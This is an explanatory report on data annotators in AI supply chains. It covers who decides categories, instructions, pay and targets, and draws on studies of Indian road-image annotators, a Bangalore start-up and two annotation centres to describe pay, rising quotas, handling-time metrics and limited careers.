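# Data annotators in AI supply chains: pay, say over decisions, and careers

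## How data annotation is organised and who makes which decisions

Data annotators attach labels, ratings or written answers to data so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. They seldom work for the company that builds the system. Most work through a supplier, which may be an annotation firm that hires them and sells the labelled data, or a platform, a website that passes tasks to freelancers. The client is the organisation that orders and pays for the data. "Data worker" is a wider term that also covers content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media, and people who correct AI systems while they run.

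*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of annotation: labelling data, judging it, and producing new data such as captions. As chatbots have spread, the work has shifted towards judging and producing data.

### Two tasks

Suppose a carmaker wants a camera to detect pedestrians. It collects street photographs, and an annotator draws a rectangle around every pedestrian in each one. A learning program then adjusts itself until its own rectangles match. Some cases are unclear, such as whether a woman pushing a bicycle or a man on a billboard counts as a pedestrian. If a van hides someone's legs, the rectangle could stop at the van or continue to where the feet must be. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes annotators who received conflicting instructions on whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt.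 The program learns whichever answer the annotators apply. If the instructions leave out people pushing bicycles, the camera will probably tend to miss them too.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes the work of Katya, a writer who lost her content-marketing work to AI. She took a job with Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, and joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, and then a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

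A computer can automatically check whether a piece of code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error. No such test exists for advertising copy or a financial analysis, and AI companies therefore pay professionals to write criteria for judging the model's answers. For a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit, a trainer might require that the answer state the sum, set a date for repayment and invent no laws. Developers can then score thousands of the model's attempts against these criteria and adjust the model towards the attempts that score highest.

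The annotator with the street photograph applies categories that somebody else drew up, while an expert trainer like Katya writes part of the standard. Katya had no authority beyond that. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not tell her what the project was for. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

### From the client to the annotator and back

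Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the chain in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*. They visited three offices of the annotation firm Sama in Kenya and Uganda in 2023.

The client's engineers choose the photographs, write the annotation instructions and set the accuracy they require. They may first try the task on a small batch themselves. A manager at the annotation firm assigns the order to a team, whose lead trains the annotators and hands out the work. Annotators mark the images. Quality analysts, often former annotators with a record of accuracy, check some or all of the labels and return the faulty ones. The firm delivers the batch to the client, who audits it and can send it back to be redone. The client normally trains the model itself, out of the annotators' sight.

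Questions about unclear cases go up the same hierarchy. When an analyst finds a case that the instructions do not cover, the firm raises it with the client, who may change the instructions. The annotator who first notices the woman with the bicycle can therefore reach the person who decides, but only through the analyst and the firm's managers, any of whom can drop the question. Platforms mostly lack even this route. The client posts the task, software or the client's own staff check the results, and nobody coordinates the workers.

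The chain can also be longer than it looks. Katya reached Mercor through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. According to Privacy International, Kenyan annotators on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large American data company. African participants consulted for *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study the German development agency GIZ commissioned from the Aapti Institute, described so many layers of subcontracting that workers struggled to identify who was responsible for their wages. A single client can also use many suppliers. Silva's investigation for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, used public sources to link Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia to at least 30 suppliers in total, 18 of which worked for Amazon.

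### The decisions along the way

Eight decisions on this route shape both the data and the job.

- **Purpose.** The client decides what the data are for and often keeps it quiet. GIZ's African participants spoke of annotators drawing boxes and polygons with no explanation of the dataset or its later use. On Remotasks, some projects carried code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".
- **Categories.** These too are the client's. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a paper on participatory annotation workshops, small groups of researchers and AI practitioners draw up most labelling schemes. The choice goes beyond names. One researcher told Harvey and colleagues about coding trial transcripts for stereotypes of women. Coding by the sentence would have counted a repeated remark three times, and coding by the exchange counted it once. The team chose the exchange because coders agreed more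 often, and lost the repetition, which affects how listeners take a remark.
- **Instructions.** The client writes them, and a firm can ask for changes. They have to cover the odd cases and still be short enough for people to read.
- **Tool.** The client chooses, usually between its own software and the supplier's. Sama offered both. A tool with no button for "cannot tell" removes doubt from the data before anyone sees it.
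- **Price.** Client and supplier agree a price, and the supplier sets wages out of it. The bargaining is lopsided, since a single client can bring in between 14 and 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue, by Silva's figures. On some platforms software sets the pay. Former Scale AI employees described a mechanism that moved rates with the number of annotators available and the urgency of the order.
- **Deadline.** The client sets it. Firms turn it into daily targets, and some track average handling time, the mean time per task against an agreed baseline.
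- **Errors.** The client fixes the required accuracy rate, the share of labels that checkers accept, and quality analysts apply it. Every project at Sama had to reach at least 95 per cent, and some makers of self-driving vehicles asked for 98 or 99.
- **Credit.** The client decides whether to mention the annotators at all. Many research papers do not describe their annotation process, as Harvey and colleagues point out. An exception is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers report on annotators. Its researchers describe their own twelve annotators by academic post, origin and hours, and put the cost of their time at about 6,300 euros.

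Decisions about what counts as an error can affect annotators' pay and jobs. Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources: the annotator did not follow the instructions, the instructions were ambiguous, the data did not hold enough information to decide, the answer depended on personal values, or the wrong sort of annotator gave it, as when a machine answers a question about human preferences. Only the first is a mistake by the annotator in the ordinary sense. But if two annotators disagree about the woman with the bicycle, the records look the same whether one was careless or the instructions never mentioned bicycles. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. High agreement does not prove that the labels are good, because a whole team can misread an instruction in the same way.

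Their own map of decisions is slanted. Nine of their ten interviewees had managed annotation projects, and all held research posts in North America. The map covers categories, interfaces and measures of quality in detail, and includes the structure of payment. It omits decisions about purpose, deadline and credit, perhaps because project managers take them as given.

### Working arrangements and pay

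Four arrangements recur. Their edges blur, but they differ in who employs the annotator and who checks the work.

| Arrangement | Annotator's usual status | Usual pay | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Independent contractor | By the task | The client or its software |
| Annotation firm | Employee, often on a short contract | Salary or hourly wage, sometimes with bonuses | Quality analysts, then the client |
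| Impact sourcing | As in an annotation firm | As in an annotation firm | As in an annotation firm |
| Marketplace for expert trainers | Independent contractor, often part-time | By the hour | Other workers, then the client |

Amazon opened the best-known platform, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. Platforms give clients quick, cheap access to thousands of workers, but Muldoon and colleagues found that these workers rarely have special training, and the client may have to do the costly checking itself. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers enter the trade through global platforms as independent providers, while companies, call centres and start-ups recruit only some.

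Annotation firms charge more, but they offer supervision, confidentiality and workers who remember the last project. Sama kept records of which workers had mastered which types of task. Impact sourcing firms run the same kind of business but deliberately recruit from poor or excluded groups. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, promoted digital work as a way out of poverty for underemployed people in East Africa.

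Marketplaces for expert trainers are the newest way of organising annotation. Mercor, founded in 2023, places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Silva classes it as a crowdwork platform, which is fair in terms of employment status. Some clients also run annotation themselves, with in-house staff or private platforms such as Microsoft's.

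Annotators paid by the task earn less when the work is slow, the instructions are unclear or the client rejects the result, and on many platforms the client pays only for work it accepts. Hourly pay removes some of that risk, but only while the project lasts, and Katya's lasted two days. On 4 December 2026 the job board AITraining.jobs reported in *The AI Training Rate Card* that, for the typical kind of work, the best-paying marketplace open to US residents advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. These are advertised rates, and nobody knows how many hours of work came with each. A salary is steadier but not always higher. A Filipino annotator interviewed by Eco-Business for *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* started in 2019 on 12,000 pesos (US$218) a month and later made about 40,000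 as a freelance video annotator.

The contract between the client and the annotation firm usually takes one of two forms. In a contract by volume, the client pays for each accepted label. If the client pays five cents a rectangle and the annotator earns a fixed wage, the firm takes in $3 an hour at 60 rectangles and $4.50 at 90, so it gains from any increase in speed that keeps accuracy above the threshold. In a contract by headcount, the client rents a number of annotators for a set period, such as fifty for six months. The firm's income then doesn't depend on speed, but the client bears the cost of slow work and so has a reason to ask for reports on how long each task takes.

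### What kinds of evidence exist

Most of what researchers know about annotators comes from interviews, which help explain how a decision came about and what people thought of it but are poor evidence of how common anything is. Workplace observation adds things people would not think to mention or would rather not. Muldoon and colleagues combined it with 46 interviews and presentations from management at Sama. But researchers can observe only firms that let them in, and a few weeks in one company cannot show what the whole industry is like.

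Surveys reach more people, though only those who choose to answer. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, and 81 workers completed it. The union's officers had worked for the outsourcing firms being studied, so they knew what to ask and whom to ask, which outsiders often do not. But the union is likely to reach workers with a grievance more readily than those without one, so the answers are good evidence of what conditions exist but not of how common they are. The same caution applies to the survey of American data workers in the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

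A few researchers have run randomised experiments. They assign people to two groups at random, give both the same task, change one thing for one group, such as the pay or the wording of the instructions, and compare the labels. Of these methods, only this one can cleanly separate cause from coincidence. It suits short tasks on platforms, where random assignment is easy, but it can show little about how three years at an annotation firm affect someone's career.

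None of these methods yields a head count, and no reliable global one exists. The most widely circulated figure comes from *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study by Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023), which put the number of online gig workers worldwide at between 154 and 435 million. The lower figure is an estimate of registered workers based on web scraping and website traffic. The upper one comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes people who do such work only on the side. Both cover all online gig work, from freelancing to small paid tasks, as the sociologist Casilli (2023) noted in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* Brookings, in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, nonetheless presented the range as the number of "data laborers" behind AI. The range also leaves out annotators who work in a firm's office, who should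 be counted but are not online gig workers.

Annotators are hard to count. Clients do not publish the names of their suppliers, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. Pidoux and colleagues, who mapped 17 firms operating across 43 African countries, blame industry secrecy for how little outsiders had known about the supply chain. Some suppliers also sell other services, such as finance and logistics, so their total staff cannot be used to count annotators. A freelancer may have accounts on several platforms, and an account may go unused for years. There is also no agreement on whether to count content moderators, or drivers who label images between fares. For India, Eco-Business reports an industry forecast of up to a million full-time and part-time annotators by 2030 and an estimate of 50,000 freelancers on platforms, but these figures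 cover different groups at different dates. Forecasts of the sector's value also vary, from $17.1 billion by 2030 in one cited by Muldoon and colleagues to $10.2 billion by 2034 in one cited by Silva.

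## Annotators of road images in Indian firms

India has one of the world's largest annotation workforces. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators, most of whom labelled street scenes for makers of self-driving vehicles. They also interviewed ten people who manage annotation in Africa, Asia and the United States, and twelve AI practitioners, mostly in the United States, whose work depends on labelled data. The interviews ran from December 2020 to July 2021.

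All three researchers worked at Google, which itself buys labelled data, but they still strongly criticize clients. They found participants through recruitment agencies and interviewed them in English over video. Because of the pandemic, they could not watch anyone work.

### Getting hired

The job advertisements presented annotation as a way into AI. A typical one called the work well paid, reputable and part of a great new industry. More than half of the 25 annotators had taken the job because of its link to AI, and more than half expected it to lead to an engineering post in AI. One interviewer asked an applicant which self-driving cars he liked. Some of the excitement had a basis in local growth. One annotator saw the number of annotation firms in his small town grow from two or three to six or eight in a year. Nearly half had heard of their job from a friend, a classmate or a former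 student of their college.

All 25 participants had a degree in engineering or technology. Wang and colleagues at first suspected that their recruitment agency had picked only graduates, but the participants told them that the firms required such a degree but no experience. A manager in Kenya, where firms did the same, described the degree as a quick filter because it showed that an applicant could read instructions in English, use a computer and understand what the labels were for.

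Experience could even count against an applicant. One annotator (P15) said that firms preferred new graduates because they cost less, and hired experienced people only for short projects, which in her case meant two months.

The rule is probably less universal than 25 out of 25 suggests. A programme manager in India said that most hires had degrees but put the minimum at a high-school diploma. *Development of AI* (Rani, Gobel and Dhir, 2024), a brief by researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), reports that a little over half of the Indian platform and outsourcing workers surveyed in 2022 had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. That is still a lot for work in which many of the workers considered attention to small details the most important skill. An annotator of medical scans told the ILO researchers that she relied mainly on the biology she had learned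 in her tenth year of school.

A 2025 United Nations report, quoted in Zawya's *Kenyans, Ugandans gaining little from AI jobs despite high training*, calls this a waste of human capital. The report seems to be based on the same survey, so it adds little independent support.

Applicants also had to pass a coding test, in which they wrote short programs in languages such as C, Java or Python, for example to check whether a number is odd or even. None of the 25 had needed to write code at work since, because separate technical teams maintained the software. A few justified the test by saying that some open-source annotation tools accept extensions, but those require HTML or Python, and the firms also tested C and Java. Wang and colleagues think the test made the job look more technical and the selection more rigorous. It probably also made the advertisements easier to believe. None of the participants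 called the test unfair or unnecessary.

Training usually took two weeks, though two companies spent three or four. In some firms a team lead gave a presentation, and others gave annotators videos or brochures to study alone. The training covered the tool and the steps of a task but little about how the labels would be used to train models, and parts of it were out of date.

Annotators learned more on the job. One took two weeks to work out the software's keyboard shortcuts by himself and then became much faster. Another found that he made fewer mistakes if he looked through the whole folder before marking the first image, and then scanned each image in one direction. Such tricks could spread in the few days of briefing before a new project, but firms in a hurry skipped it. Annotators who joined halfway through a project sat beside a colleague and watched.

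### The rising target

Annotators began each day by correcting the images from the day before that a quality analyst had sent back. These corrections did not count towards the daily target.

The team lead could set that target from past projects and the client's deadline. Another method was a trial in which the best, an average and the worst annotator each worked through some of the new images, and their mean output became everyone's target. Slower annotators will miss such a target from the first day. Annotators had no say in the target, and firms commonly raised it as soon as most of the team could reach it.

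P15 said her daily target was 30 images one week, then 40, then 50, and finally 65. In an eight-hour day, that cut the time she had for each image from 16 minutes to about 7. She also spoke of working ten or eleven hours a day, which would give her nine or ten minutes an image at the highest target. No employer in the study, including hers, paid for the extra time.

The figure for a quality analyst, who had to check every label in every file, was 250 images a day, or less than two minutes per image. Firms usually had one analyst for four or five annotators. Five annotators labelling 50 images a day each produce 250, but at 65 each they produce 325, so the last increase either overloaded the analyst or required more analysts. Scripts helped by finding missing boxes, which left people to judge such things as whether a box was the right size.

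A higher daily target lowers the firm's labor cost per image, and the firm keeps the savings when the client pays by volume. Wang and colleagues report no salaries, but *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) gives the starting wage at Infolks, an annotation firm in Kerala, as 15,000 rupees a month. That is about $200, or $9 a day over 22 working days. At that wage, each image would cost a firm about 30 cents if an annotator labeled 30 a day, and 14 cents if they labeled 65.

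Some of the increase may be fair. Annotators get faster as they learn the keyboard shortcuts, and a target meant for the first week would soon leave them idle, though measuring how much skill grows with practice would take experiments rather than interviews. The figures also come from one person, and while Wang and colleagues describe the practice as common, they do not say how steep the increases were elsewhere.

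A target that ignores the kind of work is harder to defend. Drawing boxes round a few pedestrians is quick, but in semantic segmentation the annotator assigns every pixel to a category such as tree, road or pavement. Rani and colleagues say that fully segmenting one image can take up to two hours. At that rate an annotator finishes four images a day. One annotator in Wang and colleagues' study said his team had to deliver the same number of images whichever technique the project used. Several annotators said they preferred easy tasks, which makes sense when slow images count the same as quick ones towards the target.

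Firms measured accuracy as well as speed. After the analyst's check, a senior analyst checked a sample, and then a project manager looked at the data before delivery. By then about 98 per cent of the labels were usually correct, though three annotators said that their companies wanted no errors at all. The annotators did not cause all the errors. One tool moved the boxes out of place shortly before it crashed, and because a script could not detect this, the team depended on an analyst who knew about the crashes. Annotators mostly missed their targets because of unclear instructions, poor images and awkward tools, none of which they could fix themselves. Some firms also time each task.

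### The dry grass and the magnifying glass

Annotators raised problems in chat groups, usually with a screenshot, and only what the team could not settle itself went up to the client.

One annotator's team had labelled the grass beside a road. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that was missing from the original instructions. The annotator objected that the distinction was often impossible to make, because summer pictures showed the difference but the team had to label pictures from every season. He also thought the distinction was sometimes irrelevant to the car. As he understood it, a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres from any object it detects, so it will never reach the grass behind a roadside fence. His superiors dismissed this as laziness.

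He may have been wrong, since the client could have wanted the distinction for a purpose unrelated to fences, such as teaching the car where it can safely pull over. But the firm had hired engineering graduates because it expected them to understand what the labels were for, and when one of them used that understanding, he got no explanation.

Another annotator suggested adding a magnifying-glass icon to the client's tool so that people could see at once how to enlarge a small image, and the client's team adopted the idea. This was the only case in the 25 interviews of anyone adopting an annotator's suggestion.

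Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the difference between them is plausible. The icon helped annotators work faster without changing the client's categories, whereas accepting the objection about the grass would have required the client to change the instructions or pay for work it had already rejected. One annotator said the label "no class", for objects that fit no category, depended simply on what the client liked.

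### Promotion and its ceiling

Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months, one of them after three, and promotion to senior quality analyst was also quick. Twenty-two of the 25 had been promoted at least once within a firm, but only 13 held a post above annotator. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. Some people may have lost their rank when they changed firms, or may have counted "senior annotator" as a promotion. Only two had risen above senior quality analyst. The firms have many annotators and very few managers, so there are few higher posts to move into.

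Even these counts probably make promotion look easier than it is, because the researchers deliberately looked for people at different levels. Half of the interviewees held a post above annotator, but with one analyst for every four or five annotators, only about a fifth of a team can be analysts at any time.

Pay rose only with promotion. One annotator with more than four years in the trade said her biggest frustration was that no firm she had worked for gave yearly raises. Even promotion may not have raised pay much. In the ILO's survey of Indian outsourcing firms, annotators earned an average of $2.50 an hour and quality analysts $2.00. This is hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues heard. The analysts in the survey may have worked for lower-paying firms, or longer hours may have reduced their hourly pay. Rani and colleagues do not explain the gap.

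All eight interviewed managers who ran annotation companies said that annotators typically stay for 12 to 18 months. Stays are short partly because pay is flat and partly because firms hire people for a project and dismiss them when it ends. P15 gave such dismissals as her reason for not wanting to continue in the trade. Some firms also liked to refresh their workforce, which they saw as a way to make it more diverse. Wang and colleagues point out that turnover cannot bring diversity while those firms keep recruiting the same kind of graduate in the same way.

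Annotation jobs need not be short. One manager's company had its own annotators in the United States, who had been with it for more than three years, while the outside firm's annotators kept changing. Annotators who left a firm did not always leave the trade, since 14 of the 25 interviewees had more than 18 months' experience of annotation.

Only one of the 25 had reached data science, thanks to online data analytics courses he took on his own. A manager in Kenya estimated that about 10 per cent of annotators could move into technical roles such as software engineering, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the true share is smaller. Their own figures cannot settle this, because even if 10 per cent of annotators made the move, a random group of 25 would include at most one of them more than a quarter of the time. The group was also not random, since an agency that looks for annotators will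 mostly miss the ones who left to become engineers.

The managers did not really know where annotators went next. Two mentioned people who had opened small businesses such as grocery shops or become freelancers. The annotators found it hard to get into freelancing because many had worked on only one kind of project, and practice with one tool did not always carry over to another. Some therefore worried that their work had too little variety.

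Other research also finds a gap between the promise and the job. According to Rani and colleagues, many outsourcing firms lure recruits by telling them they will eventually become data scientists. One Indian annotator took such a job after attending a data science training camp. After three months, she realised that labelling images for the car industry had nothing to do with what she had learned at the camp.

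### How one company closed the way into engineering

This could simply mean that annotation teaches nothing an engineer needs. But *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI* (Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli, 2024) describes a Bangalore start-up where annotators used to become engineers. The start-up, which the paper calls PriceWise, uses AI to find the same product in different online shops so that retailers can compare prices. Annotators find the matches the software misses and check the ones it makes. Chandhiramowuli joined the team online as an intern for six weeks in spring 2021, and the two researchers interviewed 20 people, including three former annotators who had changed teams.

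One of those was Kishore, the second person to join the annotation team. After two years he moved to data engineering. A year later he was a senior engineer, and he went on to product development. He told the researchers that he used to finish his annotation in half a day and then sit with the developers to learn how they wrote code, working 16 or 17 hours a day. At the time, the company had at most 30 employees, all in one room.

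By 2021 the company had a couple of hundred employees. Venture capitalists had invested, and managers began to watch revenue per employee and tried to get more work out of fewer annotators. They sent annotation to outside firms in smaller cities and hired new annotators through an agency. The annotation team shrank from 30 or 40 people in 2015 to about 20, and only its manager and team leads still dealt with the developers. Agency workers heard that they might become employees after about six months, but at least four had been waiting for more than a year. It had become nearly impossible to change teams within three years of joining. Managers still told Kishore's story as proof that the company supported people who worked hard.

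As before, the annotators were mostly young science and engineering graduates who wanted technical jobs, but their access to developers had changed. Kishore needed remarkable stamina. He also needed a developer to sit next to, which his successors did not have.

The work had also become narrower. Annotators used a tool that existed only at PriceWise, and as the software improved, more of the job consisted of confirming or rejecting its matches. One asked why the team could not also do the web crawling that produced the product lists, since that would teach them something useful. None of the annotators wanted a career in annotation, and another found that after two years in the job she had no technical experience to show other employers.

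PriceWise is a single company, and its annotators labeled images of skirts and other goods, not roads. They were also closer to engineering than most of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed, because they worked inside the company that built the AI. At an annotation firm, the technical staff mostly build annotation tools, and the engineers who train the models work for the client, often on another continent, so even an annotator as energetic as Kishore would have few developers to learn from.

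### Pride, and the benefits of a job

Most of the 25 annotators nevertheless spoke well of the work. They knew that AI systems depend on labelled data, and several said they were proud to supply it. One said the car would predict wrongly if his labels were wrong, so he had to get them right. Another enjoyed a video project because it let her see snow. For some it was an easy first job that needed no special knowledge. Others had lost patience with the repetition, and one said that "a 6th grader can do it" with some training.

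The founder of Infolks takes a different view of credit. In an interview that Sarkar quotes, he compared annotators with the labourers who built the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper. In his view, the labourers are satisfied with being paid while the engineer gets the credit. Sarkar objects that annotation is not like building work, because annotators have to make judgements that suit the system the client wants. The client's rejection of the grass labels is a small example of how much such a judgement can matter.

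Formal employment also brought benefits that platforms do not offer. Wang and colleagues list a fixed salary, leave, insurance, a pension, equipment and an office, and they noticed that working for an annotation company carried some prestige. In the ILO's Indian survey, the typical worker also earned slightly more at a firm, with median hourly pay of $2.00 in outsourcing firms and $1.70 on platforms. Average pay was higher on platforms, at $3.70 an hour against $2.20, because a few platform workers earned a great deal.

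Rani and colleagues found that most workers in outsourcing firms in India and Kenya had none of these benefits, because they were on temporary contracts or were paid by the day, hour or task. In *The human cogs in the AI machine*, Rani and Williams concluded from surveys of annotators and content moderators in the two countries that an advanced degree did not protect workers from poor conditions and unfair pay. Salaried annotators can also lose their jobs, as about a third of those Wang and colleagues interviewed did in the pandemic. By the time of the interview, three had found another annotation job and five were still looking.

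### Out of the client's sight

All twelve AI practitioners said they cared most about the quality and cost of the data. One reason to pay an annotation firm's higher price was that engineers had been hired to build AI and did not want to manage a crowd of workers.

According to Wang and colleagues, this arrangement made annotators less visible to clients. On a platform, a client may at least exchange messages with the people who do the task, but a firm's managers stand between the client and the salaried annotators. The practitioners knew little or nothing about who the annotators were, how the firm had trained them or how they did the work. They did not know that the firm required a degree, or what sort of career its recruits had hoped for.

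The evidence for a change over time is weaker than the evidence for how little clients knew. Wang and colleagues did not compare the same clients before and after they switched, and clients often have little contact with annotators on platforms too. It does seem clear that clients are partly paying for distance from the annotators. Two of the twelve practitioners thought contact unnecessary, but more accepted that knowing how the data was produced would improve its quality in the long run. Only one, a technical lead in the United States, told the annotators how much their labels had improved the model. That lead's team also hid test questions among the ordinary tasks to find annotators who were struggling.

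### Hiring rules in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from the last two years covers whom clients want more than what annotators go on to do. The degree requirement has continued beyond road images. *DRISHTIKON* (2025), which tests how well language models understand Indian culture, chose annotators from many Indian states for their command of regional languages. It also required at least a bachelor's degree, although a degree does not guarantee that someone knows a region's customs.

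*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip company NVIDIA, is a better comparison with the coding test. The benchmark tests AI agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Twenty-five annotators and reviewers, 56 per cent of them from India, went through recordings of such agents and judged at each step which goal the agent was pursuing and whether it was making progress. The supplier recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree and six months' experience of this kind of annotation, and they also had to pass tests in English and in Linux, an operating system.

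Some of the technical knowledge is useful here. The supplier gave programming tasks to a technical group, for which it sought engineering graduates with practical coding experience. But 40 per cent of the non-technical group, whose work did not call for coding, also had engineering degrees. Experience, which P15 thought had counted against her, had become a requirement. The pace also differed, with a single task taking between 5 and 20 hours. A reviewer first labelled each task independently, and if the two disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the steps, the annotator had to revise the work.

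None of this shows whether such annotators go on to better jobs. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a paper on India's gig economy, proposes a career ladder for people who do data tasks on platforms. Workers on the second tier would do skilled annotation and checking. Those on the third would mentor newcomers and help the organisations that supply the tasks revise the marking criteria, so someone like the annotator with the dry grass could help write the rule. So far the ladder is only a proposal.

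## Counting and targets in two Indian annotation centres

A year after the video interviews for *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang joined a study of two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns, published as *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Chandhiramowuli, the lead researcher, who had earlier interned at PriceWise, made four week-long visits between June and August 2022. She watched eight teams for 160 hours, sat in on training, and talked with 30 annotators, 8 team leads and 7 managers at their desks, over lunch and on the bus. She also recorded nine interviews of about 70 minutes each, all with senior team leads and managers who had been there for at least five years. The annotators' views therefore come from shorter conversations, some within earshot of colleagues.

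The centres work for a company that the paper calls Data Futures. Its Bangalore headquarters wins the contracts and passes them to six affiliated centres. The company wanted to learn which practices worked well in its centres, and it required the researchers to keep business data confidential. Chandhiramowuli and Wang were both at Google Research during the project. But Chandhiramowuli also spoke the local languages, had done annotation work herself and, as a woman, got to know colleagues easily in offices where more than half the staff were women. Most annotators were recent graduates in their twenties. The paper gives no pay figures.

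### The client's roster

One project, at a centre called Chandra DF in the paper, served shops without tills, where cameras and weight sensors tracked what customers picked up and software billed them when they left. When the software could not identify a shopper or work out a bill, a team of nearly 100 annotators in India checked the video and corrected the bill within a few minutes or so. The client also used their corrections as training data.

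The client had a headcount contract and decided each week how many people should work each shift. It usually wanted the most people from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., when North American shops were busy. In the paper's example, the night shift needs 35 people on a Tuesday and 43 on a Sunday. The client also asked for more people during matches, because some of the shops were in stadiums.

Annotators got six days off a month, alternating between one and two a week, with no guarantee of a weekend or of two days together. They could swap days with a colleague if the manager agreed. The example roster does not quite fit the six-day rule, because it requires 611 shifts a week from 96 people, which leaves 61 days off, less than one each. Giving everyone an average of a day and a half off a week would take about 111 people. The roster is only an illustration, and the real project may have had spare staff,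 but the example shows how the client's numbers limit rest, since twelve people can be off on the Thursday and only six on the Friday.

The paper does not name the client, and nothing in it suggests that the client is Amazon, which runs the best-known technology of this kind. Amazon did use workers in India for similar tasks, though. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* reported that more than 1,000 people there were labelling video and double-checking some transactions in mid-2022. Amazon disputed the number and, in a reply quoted in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Don't believe the headlines*, said that these workers did not watch live video to produce receipts. Amazon says its system now runs in more than 360 third-party locations in five countries.

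### Minutes per task

Almost every project at the two centres used an hourly tracker, a spreadsheet in which annotators entered how many tasks they had finished each hour. One team lead told her team to complete at least 25 events an hour and to go to lunch only when they had. That target allows an average of 2.4 minutes per event, and if one event takes ten minutes, the other 24 must average about 2.1 minutes.

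The team correcting shop bills could not work to an hourly target, because the number of cases depended on the shops. Six might arrive in one hour and 20 in the next. Managers there used average handling time instead, so that waiting between cases did not count against anyone. At the end of each day an internal support team worked out this average for each type of task and for each annotator. It coloured the figure green if it was at or below the baseline agreed with the client, and red if it was above. Team leads saw the results the next day.

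| Type of task | Agreed baseline | Mean of seven daily averages | Days over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label an interaction | 1.1 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 0 |
| Match a person | 1.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 1 |
| Check a bill | 4.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 7 |
| Confirm a shopper | 0.9 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 1 |

The paper alters the handling times and task details for confidentiality, so the table shows how the system worked but not annotators' actual speeds. At the baseline of 4.9 minutes per bill, an annotator checks about 12 bills an hour, and at 7.2 minutes, the average on the slowest day, about 8. A night shift of 37 doing nothing else would check about 450 bills an hour at the first speed and 310 at the second, and the client would pay the same for both.

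A single difficult shopper can also turn an average red. Once, an adult came in with three children, who ran between the aisles picking things up while the adult put many of the items back. Three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following the video of one child, and then agreed on what the family had left with. If an annotator checks eleven ordinary bills in 4.5 minutes each and then spends 20 minutes on a family like this, her average rises to 5.8 minutes, well over the baseline, although she was faster than the baseline on every other bill.

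The client received an end-of-day report listing the number of tasks received, carried over from the day before, finished and pending, along with the number of annotators and their hours. When the annotation tool failed for three hours, the centre recorded it in one line under the table. Weekly, monthly and quarterly reports added trends in speed and accuracy, but had no space for annotators' observations about the data.

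### Errors and goodwill

Whenever a quality analyst changed an annotator's answer, the centre logged an error against the annotator and used these errors to calculate their accuracy rate. Every answer counted as right or wrong, so the annotator got an error even when a blurred video could support their answer as well as the analyst's.

In the shop project, the client had not paid for any quality analysts, but the centre checked every task at its own expense and found 99.5 per cent correct. A manager hoped these results would persuade the client to fund a checking team.

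Managers combined all these figures into a performance score from 1 to 4, made up of productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". For goodwill, managers asked whether the annotator was compliant and flexible, took on tasks without being asked and supported teammates, and whether they often requested time off or took unplanned leave.

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that the counts could not capture collaboration. This is true of the error log and the handling times, which credit each answer to one person, but the goodwill score included a question about helping teammates. The bigger problem is that the goodwill score also rewarded obedience. An annotator could presumably gain points for helping a teammate and lose them for arguing with an instruction, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. The paper does not explain how managers weighted the score's three parts, or whether the score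 affected pay. Managers did examine someone's work more closely if their accuracy or hourly count was low.

### Bargaining over the baseline

The centres set targets by benchmarking, a trial of about an hour similar to those Wang and colleagues described. For each new type of task, a manager proposed the trial average to the client, and work started only once the client agreed. Annotators usually saw the data before anyone else at the centre and supplied the timings, but managers and senior team leads negotiated the targets.

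In a mapping project at the other centre, Veera DF, the team measured 50 tasks an hour. The client wanted 60 to 70, which would have cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. It said it had also tried some samples. Clients also argued that the team had managed 100 an hour on the last few batches and might do more on the new one because the task had changed a little. If the two sides could not agree, they held a call. The paper does not give the final figure for the mapping project, but the client still expected 60 to 70.

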